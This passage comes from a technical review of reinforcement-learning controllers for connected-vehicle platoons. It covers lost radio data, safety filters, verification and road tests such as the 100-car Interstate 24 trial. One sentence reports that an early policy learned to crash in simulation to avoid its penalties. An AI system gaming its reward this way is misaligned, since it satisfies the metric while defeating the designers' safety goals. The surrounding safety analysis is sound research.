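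The simulations suggest that the changing gains did little harm. Yi and colleagues put ten of their cars behind a leader that braked at up to 7.6 m/s². Each car's acceleration fluctuated less than that of the car ahead. The ratio between the two rose from 0.45 for the first follower to 0.86 for the tenth, leaving the last car with about 3% of the leader's fluctuation. In a platoon of 100, every ratio stayed below 1. Yi and colleagues attribute the 2% of drives that amplified the disturbance mainly to unbalanced starting positions, such as a large initial gap that the car sped up to close. This is plausible, but they don't check whether changes in the gains contributed.

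Lost messages are a more serious problem for the guarantee. For positive kₚ, the requirement that C is at least zero becomes:

h²kₚ + 2h·kᵥ + 2kₐ ≥ 2

With kₚ = 0.2 and the other values above, the left side is 2.74. If the message is lost, the radio term is zero and the left side falls to 1.34. Oscillations with a period of about 20 seconds then grow by 6% from each car to the next, or by more than 80% over ten cars. These gains would still pass the program's check, because it assumes that the radio term works.

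The program could instead set kₐ to zero whenever a message is missing and search again. Raising kᵥ to 0.9 would be enough in this example. But without radio, no gains pass if the time gap is less than twice the lag, the same limit Ma and colleagues found for ACC. If a car had a lag of 0.5 seconds and a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the search would find nothing, and the car would keep using gains that amplify disturbances.

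Extra delay can also violate the condition. The same gains satisfy it with a delay of 0.2 seconds but not with 0.5 seconds, when oscillations with a period of about six seconds grow by 3.5% per car. Yi and colleagues tested only the 0.2-second delay that their formula assumes.

The condition still holds when measurements are wrong, but it is less useful. A car whose sensor overestimates the gap settles too close to the car ahead, even with gains that pass every test. The condition also sets a minimum for the gains, so a policy can't respond to noisy sensors by lowering all of them. Raising kᵥ from 0.5 to 0.9 to make up for a lost message would make the command 80% more sensitive to noise in the relative speed.

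### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the policy alone and changes its command only when the command would break a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, use the gap minus the distance covered in a minimum time gap T:

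margin = g − T·v

The filter lets the margin shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so the car approaches the edge ever more slowly. With γ for that proportion, the rule limits the acceleration u:

u ≤ [(v₀ − v) + γ·(g − T·v)] / T

In their simulations, T is 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 10 metres behind another at 28 m/s, then has a margin of 1 metre. If γ is 1 per second, the car's acceleration can be at most (−2 + 1)/0.3, or −3.3 m/s². If the policy outputs −1 m/s², the filter brakes at 3.3 m/s² instead.

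If the sensor reads 12 metres, the limit becomes +3.3 m/s² and the filter passes the policy's weak braking unchanged. The filter still applies its 9-metre minimum to the reading, so the real gap can shrink to 7 metres. If the gap reading froze and the relative speed reading froze at zero, the filter wouldn't intervene at all as the car ahead braked.

The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state and every command obeys the limit, according to *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes an earlier design for a single automated car. If sensor errors have a known maximum, engineers can keep the guarantee by subtracting that maximum from the readings. In this example, allowing for a gap reading up to 2 metres too long and a relative speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too high would add 2.5 metres to the minimum gap. A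 fixed allowance cannot cover a frozen reading because the error keeps growing.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues extended the filter to protect human-driven cars. An automated car can speed up to make room for a driver who is closing in from behind. To do this, its filter needs predictions of what the surrounding vehicles will do, which a neural network supplies. The team measured the network's errors on separate data, then added a margin meant to cover such errors 99% of the time. The margin covers errors in predicted accelerations, but not errors in the car's own gap reading.

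The simulation had seven vehicles, two of them automated, behind a lead vehicle. In training, the leader's speed varied only slightly. In a test where a vehicle ahead braked at 3 m/s² for four seconds, the unfiltered policy led to a collision, while the filtered policy and an ordinary car-following model avoided one. In another test, a human-driven car accelerated at 2.5 m/s² for 4.5 seconds towards the car in front, and only the designs with a filter prevented a crash. In gentler traffic, the filter increased the average headway from 1.98 to 2.10 seconds and the average speed error from 3.17 to 3.83 m/s.

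The design assumes that every vehicle, including human-driven ones, has a radio. Lost messages would mainly weaken the protection for cars behind, because the limit on the car's own gap depends only on quantities that on-board sensors can measure.

### Filters that check whether the car can still stop

The simple filter can also fail with perfect data. If the car ahead in the example were 12 metres away and travelling at 25 m/s, the limit would be −6.7 m/s². The simulated cars can brake at only 5 m/s², so no available command obeys the rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

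Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, avoid this by looking further ahead. Their filter accepts a command only if it predicts that every vehicle could then brake to a standstill along its route without a collision. The filter therefore always has at least one safe option at the next step, which is to brake every vehicle to a stop.

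They tested this on policies that collide often, in simulated traffic at a roundabout and an intersection, with 60 one-minute runs for each filter.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee failed | Switches to the braking manoeuvre per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Best filter that checks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Braking checked over a fixed period | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
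| Policy's command or full fallback, nothing between | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| The new filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a moment when no permitted command satisfied the rule. Training with the new filter also made the policy safer when run without it, reducing its collision rate from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. That would help if the filter failed while the policy still had good data.

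The guarantee assumes that all vehicles are automated, that they move exactly as the model predicts, and that communication is reliable and free of delay. The filter keeps vehicles only 10 centimetres apart, which leaves little margin for errors caused by old data. Even a receiver that used the reported speed to update a position 0.2 seconds old would be off by 12 centimetres if the other vehicle had been braking at 6 m/s² since the report.

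In a platoon, the same kind of filter would compare stopping distances, which are sensitive to errors in speed. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², reading the predecessor's speed 0.5 m/s too high overstates its stopping distance by 2.5 metres.

### Learning combined with predictive control

Another way to limit the harm a policy can do is to let it make only less dangerous decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control* (Mallick, Battocletti and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses only the gears. Model predictive control (MPC) sets the engine torque and the brakes, with a separate controller in each vehicle. Optimising gears and speeds together is too slow for real-time use, but fixing the gears first leaves a much simpler problem. In simulated motorway driving, this greatly reduced computation, while fuel use and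 tracking stayed close to those of the full optimisation.

A bad gear choice could waste fuel or limit the available torque, but the policy never commands the brakes. A simple rule also provides gear choices in parallel with the network, so the optimisation always has a solution.

However, Mallick and colleagues let the optimiser violate the safe-distance limit at a large penalty, because a strict limit would leave it with no solution whenever a vehicle was already too close. They acknowledge that keeping the safe distance is "not theoretically guaranteed", and suggest a separate emergency controller for such cases but don't design one.

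Each controller also needs the positions of the vehicles ahead and behind over the whole planning period, which it must either receive or assume. If an assumed position is wrong, the optimiser can plan a gap that is too short without detecting a violation.

### Detecting faults and switching to a fallback

If a controller is safe only with good data, the car could detect bad data and switch to something else. Abdollahi Biron and Pisu, in *Distributed Fault Detection and Estimation for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control System*, do the detection part for a conventional CACC platoon. Each car runs a mathematical model of its own motion and compares the predictions with its sensors. Two warning signals measure the disagreement, and their combination identifies the fault:

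| Fault | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | On | On |
| Position sensor | Off | On |
| Engine or brakes | On | Off |

In a ten-minute simulation with three vehicles, the method distinguished a speed bias of 0.5 m/s, a slowly growing position error and a 1% actuator error. The car can also estimate the size of a sensor fault and correct the reading before sending it to other vehicles, which would stop the error from spreading along the platoon.

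The simulation introduced one fault at a time. If the position sensor and the brakes failed together, both signals would switch on and the car would wrongly diagnose a speed sensor fault. The method also assumes an ideal network. Abdollahi Biron and Pisu leave lost messages to future work and don't include a switch to a fallback.

Such a switch can guarantee safety only if the car detects the fault quickly enough. If both cars can brake equally hard and the time gap is 0.6 seconds, the following car has 0.6 seconds to detect the fault, switch modes and start braking before it begins to use up the standstill distance. In the earlier example of a frozen radar, an alarm that triggers at a speed mismatch of 1.5 m/s would take half of that time. TRACER took far longer to detect a frozen speed reading.

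The fallback also has to work without the faulty data, so the car cannot fall back on ACC when its radar fails. It could instead use the positions in radio messages to open a longer gap, or hand over to the driver, who needs several seconds to respond.

### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification checks a neural network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs at once. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) applies one common method to a small cruise controller with two layers of 20 neurons:

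1. Start with a range of possible gaps and speeds.
2. Calculate a range that contains every acceleration the network could command.
3. Calculate every position and speed the cars could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat, and check whether any of these ranges includes an unsafe gap.

If none does, the controller is safe from all those starting points for the period checked. The calculation can be slow, but engineers can use a smaller network in place of the original if they know how far the two networks' outputs can differ. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) cut the time for one cruise-control check from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds this way.

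*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) splits the proof into two parts. Engineers first prove that any controller obeying certain rules is safe, and a program then checks whether the network always obeys them. Engineers can reuse the first part after retraining the network. The program checked cruise controllers trained by reinforcement learning for every gap from 0 to 100 and every relative speed from −200 to 200. This took between 47 and 300 seconds. It found unsafe decisions in the larger network, which had four layers of 64 neurons.

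These proofs depend on the vehicle model. *NNV* (2020) presents a verification tool and uses it to check a network trained to drive using a simple linear model of the car. The network worked well with that model, but every case was unsafe when the tool used a more realistic nonlinear one.

The results cover ranges of true gaps and speeds, but not errors in measuring them. A network that is safe at every gap from 10 to 100 metres when its readings are correct may be unsafe at a true gap of 15 metres if it reads 18. To cover an error of up to 3 metres, the program would have to check that every command the network gives for readings between 12 and 18 metres is safe at a true gap of 15. This is possible in principle because the methods already work with ranges, but the proof is harder, since a network that follows closely may have no commands that are safe for the whole range.

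### A proof that covers lost radio and radar data

In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in the Presence of Communication and Radar Stochastic Data Loss*, Rezaee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a platoon in which each car may randomly lose its radar readings, its radio messages or both. They proved that if the chance of receiving all the data is above zero, every gap converges to its desired value with probability 1. They also proved that the platoon is string stable, in the sense that a bounded disturbance at the front produces bounded gap errors behind. None of the learned designs above has a proven result to match this.

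The controller gives each car an internal target speed. The car follows this target using its own speed and the slope of the road, while adapting to its unknown mass, air resistance and rolling resistance. When a radar reading and a message both arrive, the car combines the gap error and the difference in target speeds into a single error, and adjusts its target to reduce it. When data are missing, the car makes no such adjustment and the target continues to change smoothly.

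The size of the push doesn't depend on the size of the latest error, so a single reading has limited influence. The push grows for as long as errors persist. If data arrive only a tenth of the time, the push has to become about ten times as strong as with perfect reception. Because it can keep growing, the car doesn't need the reception rate in advance.

The same reasoning applies to late data. At worst, an old reading makes the car push in the wrong direction. If late data are less likely than timely data, the correct pushes outweigh the wrong ones on average, however long the delays are. Rezaee and colleagues simulated four followers with a time gap of only 0.2 seconds. Radio links lost 10% to 30% of their data, and radars lost 10%. The gap errors disappeared after about seven seconds, and the results were very similar when the longest delay rose from 0.05 to 5 seconds.

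However, a gap that eventually becomes correct may first become far too short. At 30 m/s, a time gap of 0.2 seconds and a standstill distance of 2 metres leave 8 metres between the cars. If both can brake equally hard, the follower hits the car ahead if it starts braking more than 0.27 seconds late. Suppose the follower is sent data ten times a second and each set has a 72% chance of arriving, the average in the simulation. It would miss three sets in a row about once every six seconds. An emergency stop that began during such an outage could cause a crash without contradicting the theorem.

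Rezaee and colleagues propose an extra braking term for short gaps, but it also needs data to work. They say the driver must take over if the radar fails for long. Their proof appears to require that the chance of receiving data doesn't depend on earlier losses, which rules out losses that come in bursts. It also assumes that any data received are correct. They leave noise, disturbances and attacks to future work.

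### What a learned controller would need

To match this result, a learned controller would first need an input showing which data are missing, as policies trained with a marker have. It would also need a limit on how strongly any single reading can affect it and a proof that its corrections reduce the error on average at any reception rate, neither of which an ordinary network provides.

A policy could tune the controller of Rezaee and colleagues, since their theorem holds for any positive values of the controller's main settings. But the proof assumes those settings are constant, so changing them during a drive would raise the same problem as the changing gains of Yi and colleagues. The proof would still apply if the policy chose the settings once before each drive.

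A policy could also add a small, bounded correction to the target speed's rate of change. The theorem would probably still hold, because its proof already allows for bounded changes in the motion of the car ahead, and the correction would enter the equations in the same way. Nobody appears to have proved this, however. The growing push would eventually outweigh the correction wherever the two disagreed, so learning could improve how the car reaches the right gap but not change which gap it settles at.

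Neither option would rule out collisions, because a guarantee requires a limit on how long an outage can last, and under random loss an outage can last any length of time. The car would have to impose its own limit by starting to brake once its data reach a certain age. The longer it waits to brake, the longer the gap it needs.

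## What has been shown on real vehicles?

Researchers have tested learned cruise controllers on public roads, in one case on 100 cars at once. But only one published test of such a controller on full-size vehicles appears to have used V2V messages, and none appears to have deliberately disrupted the controller's data.

| Kind of test on full-size vehicles | Number of tests | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
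| Learned cruise control without V2V messages | 3 | Four Toyota RAV4s; 100 Nissan Rogues; a passenger car |
| Learned control with V2V messages | 1 | Two electric cars |
| Learned control with faults injected on purpose | 0 | – |

Zhao Kegang and colleagues (2023), in *基于柔性演员-评论家算法的自适应巡航控制研究*, trained an ACC controller with soft actor-critic and tested it in several simulated environments and on a real passenger car. Soft actor-critic encourages a policy to keep trying varied actions during training. Zhao and colleagues argue that policies trained with DDPG and similar methods explore too little and therefore transfer poorly to new conditions.

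### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The other two tests without V2V took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In the first, four RAV4s with a learned controller drove among seven human-driven cars and kept the time gap the researchers expected from simulation. The 11% fuel saving reported for that controller came only from simulation.

The CIRCLES consortium, led by four American universities, ran the 100-car test during the morning rush hours of 14–18 November 2022. The aim was to smooth stop-and-go waves and save fuel across all traffic, not to follow closely. Each car had a human driver. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the consortium's learned controller. The consortium tested both learned controllers and controllers based on mathematical models that week (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023).

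The cars didn't communicate with each other. A central server sent them target speeds, which it calculated from average traffic speeds on road segments 500 to 800 metres long. These averages were about three minutes old. In that time, a car at 30 m/s travels 5.4 km, most of the four-mile test stretch. The server could use such data to work out roughly where traffic was slow, but not to detect that the car ahead had started to brake.

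The policy also received the car's own speed, its recent speeds or accelerations, the current ACC settings, and whether another vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead. Earlier versions received the distance to that vehicle, but the team removed this input so that the controller would work on more types of car.

The policy set only the maximum speed and time gap of the Nissan's factory ACC, which offers gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The factory system measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and controlled the throttle and brakes. A bad output could therefore make the car drive at an unsuitable speed or gap, but the policy couldn't directly override the factory system's braking.

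Training showed why such a layer is useful. The first version of the policy received penalties only for its own fuel use and strong acceleration, and it learned to crash in simulation to escape the penalties. Chu and Kalabić's reward creates the same incentive. The crashes stopped after the team made several changes at once, including longer simulated drives and a reward based on the fuel use of the learning car and the 24 vehicles behind it.

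The final controller combined two policies. One worked well in congestion but reduced average speed by 27.5% in simulated free-flowing traffic, so a second policy took over above 60 mph.

### What went wrong during the test

Nobody injected faults, but the cars met several real ones. Jang and colleagues list them by day.

| Day | Cars with the learned controller | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
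| Monday | 5 | The ACC carried out commands late; the server's speed advice was missing or stuck at default values; the check of travel direction was unreliable; the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car stopped |
| Tuesday | 8, as bad weather kept the main fleet off the road | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80, plus 10 testing changes | Some eastbound locations registered as westbound; the server was offline for about 10 minutes |
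| Thursday | More than 80, plus 10 testing changes | The server responded slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 | None |

The controller was meant to work only in westbound traffic, which the software first detected by checking whether the car's latitude was increasing. This check sometimes failed when a car stood still in a jam, because ordinary noise in its satellite position made the latitude appear to fall and the software classified the car as going the wrong way. The team replaced the check with one that compared the last ten positions with a map of the road and took a majority vote.

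The team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, with an overall minimum of 20 mph and maximum of 73 mph. The setting in a stationary car is therefore 20 mph, whatever the network outputs.

This test came closest to an experiment on lost data when the server failed. From Wednesday, a car could use the learned controller only if the server allowed it, so cars presumably returned to factory ACC during the outage. That switch was much easier than it would be in a CACC platoon, because the cars were already following at ACC distances.

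Jang and colleagues don't compare driving during the failures with driving at other times. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a related policy still worked in simulation after they removed the data about traffic farther ahead. That policy commanded acceleration directly and used the measured distance to the next vehicle, so the result may not apply to the controller used on the road.

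### Did the 100 cars smooth traffic?

In one simulation of congested traffic, fuel economy improved by 9.1% when 4% of vehicles used the learned controller. Jang and colleagues couldn't measure the equivalent saving on the road because nobody knows how that week's traffic would have moved without the test cars. Comparing days doesn't solve this, because traffic varies from day to day and the weather was bad on Tuesday, the day without the main fleet.

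They instead used recordings from 276 roadside cameras to compare vehicles at different distances behind the nearest test car. Closer vehicles varied less in speed and burned less fuel per second. For Friday's traffic slower than 23 m/s, they also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations. The result was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This measure is proportional to the square of the area that the data cover on a graph of speed against acceleration, so the area was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

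These differences are consistent with smoother traffic, but lower speeds could also explain the fuel result. Vehicles close behind a test car drove more slowly, and slower cars generally burn less fuel per second even if they don't burn less per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1.0 gram a second at 20 m/s uses 50 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 1.2 grams a second at 25 m/s uses 48. Vehicles far from any test car may also have been on emptier parts of the road.

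Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The test shows that a learned policy can run on a large fleet in real traffic if a conventional ACC controls the distance. It provides little evidence about CACC, because the gaps were two to three times as long as the 0.6-second gap Milanés and colleagues used, and the published results cover speed and fuel rather than near misses.

### The road test with V2V messages

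In *Design and Experimental Validation of a Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control System*, Wei, Zou and colleagues (2018) tested a learned CACC policy on the road with two electric cars. The policy took the gap error, relative speed and relative acceleration as inputs and output an acceleration, so it controlled the car much more directly than the CIRCLES policy did.

Wei and colleagues call their method supervised reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

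1. A network called the supervisor learns to predict how a human driver would accelerate, using recordings of real driving.
2. During training, the program blends the supervisor's command with the actor's. The weights of the two commands can change as training proceeds.
3. The actor learns both from the critic's estimates and from the difference between its own command and the supervisor's.

The supervisor made training far more reliable. All 100 training runs with it succeeded, after an average of 128 attempts at the driving task. Without it, only 34 of 100 runs succeeded, and they needed an average of 724 attempts.

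The study tested the policy in simulation and on the road, and compared it twice with a linear controller. In the first comparison, the learned policy's distance error averaged 0.48 metres and peaked at 7.50, while the linear controller's averaged 0.52 and peaked at 9.86. In the second, the learned policy's error averaged 0.23 metres and peaked at 2.84, compared with 0.43 and 5.07 for the linear controller. The learned policy's advantage was clearest in the largest errors, which matter most for safety.

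Wei and colleagues also compared time gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. The largest error was 2.50 metres at 1.2 seconds and 3.41 metres at 0.8 seconds, where the car had less room for error. At 20 m/s, a 0.8-second gap is 16 metres, so an error of 3.41 metres is about a fifth of the gap.

None of these comparisons involves lost or late messages. The policy could command at most 2 m/s² of braking or acceleration, so a driver or another system would have to handle an emergency stop. With only one follower, the test can't show whether disturbances would keep shrinking along a longer platoon.

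### Experiments with small vehicles

Small vehicles let researchers test policies on real hardware with little danger. In *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), researchers trained a policy in simulation with random noise added to its inputs and commands, then ran it, without retraining, on small vehicles at a roundabout in a model city. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), which summarises this work, travel times were 5% shorter than with a policy trained without noise. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) found that training against an adversary worked better than adding random noise.

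In both studies, the researchers added the noise or the adversary during training, then tested the small vehicles with only their ordinary imperfections. The results suggest that disturbing a policy in training helps it cope with differences between simulation and hardware, but they don't show how large a fault it could tolerate. Both studies also tested merging at a roundabout, which is a different task from holding a short gap at high speed.

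More recent work uses V2V messages. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* moved policies from a driving simulator to physical vehicles without retraining. The policy picks a general manoeuvre, a safety filter checks it, and a conventional controller carries it out. If the filter finds no safe manoeuvre, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. The paper also tests message delays that differ from those in training, but reports these tests separately from the hardware transfer. The paper is the closest published work to a hardware test with deliberate faults, although the vehicles aren't a CACC platoon.

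Li, Noyce and Huang (2025), in *Traffic Control based on CARMA Platform for Maximal Traffic Mobility and Safety*, tested a learned correction on a platoon of three small robots that drove ten laps of a circular track. A model predictive controller supplied the main command, and a neural network learned to correct the errors left by the controller's vehicle model. The network learned from the measured errors, not from rewards, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

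The correction reduced accumulated position and speed errors by more than 50% in simulation and, in the best case, by 99% on the robots. A larger improvement on the robots is expected, because a correction helps more when the vehicle model is less accurate.

Two projects from 2026 could make such tests easier. *A Scaled Three-Vehicle Platooning Platform* (Lu et al., 2026) describes a small-scale platoon with two automated followers and a leader that a person can drive. The platoon would suit fault injection well because researchers could block messages while a person brakes the leader unexpectedly. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) provides a common test of how well multi-agent policies transfer to small vehicles.

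A controller that works on small robots may not work on a motorway. During a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 centimetres, while a car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 metres.

### What simulation leaves out

*Zero-Shot Policy Transferability for the Control of a Scale Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) lists delays in carrying out commands, slack in the steering and complicated sensor behaviour as hard to model. The problems that the CIRCLES team recorded on the first day of its road test included one such delay, in the factory ACC. While developing an earlier policy that commanded acceleration, the team had assumed that a car would reach the commanded acceleration instantly.

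Processing sensor data also adds delay. The Nissans' data network didn't directly supply acceleration, so the software estimated it by averaging the last four changes in speed, measured 0.1 seconds apart. If a car suddenly began to brake at 3 m/s², the estimate would be only 0.75 m/s² after 0.1 seconds and would take 0.4 seconds to reach 3 m/s². A policy trained on exact accelerations would not have learned to allow for this lag. Alves Neto adds that sensors update at different rates and hardware timing differs from simulation. He suggests that controllers should measure delays while driving and adapt to them.

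Radio losses on a real road can affect many cars together. Suppose each of five cars receives ten messages a second and loses 10% of them. If the losses are independent, all five cars miss a message at the same moment about once every three hours. If interference across the whole channel causes every loss, this happens once a second on average. A simulator that draws each loss independently would almost never produce a moment when no car in the platoon has fresh data to pass on. The CIRCLES server outage also affected many cars together, because they all depended on the same server.

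Human drivers are the hardest part to simulate, because they react to what the automated car does. In the CIRCLES simulator, the front vehicle replayed a recorded drive, and the human-driven cars behind it followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). On a real motorway, drivers also move into gaps that a controller opens. When Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to their simulation, the learned policy still smoothed traffic, but less effectively.

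Such cut-ins could also undermine a fallback. For example, a CACC car at 30 m/s might lose its radio link and widen its gap from 18 to 33 metres. If a 5-metre car then moves into the middle of that gap, the CACC car is 14 metres behind it, which is closer than it was to the car ahead before the fallback began. Simulations of a single-lane platoon can't produce this failure because no car can cut in from another lane.

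### Production vehicles

No reliable public source reports a production vehicle that uses a learned policy for CACC. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) describe real-world use of multi-agent reinforcement learning in connected vehicles as "still in its early stages". The remaining obstacles they list include the need for reliable communication and traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles. Manufacturers publish little about their control software, so they could be using a learned component without having disclosed it.
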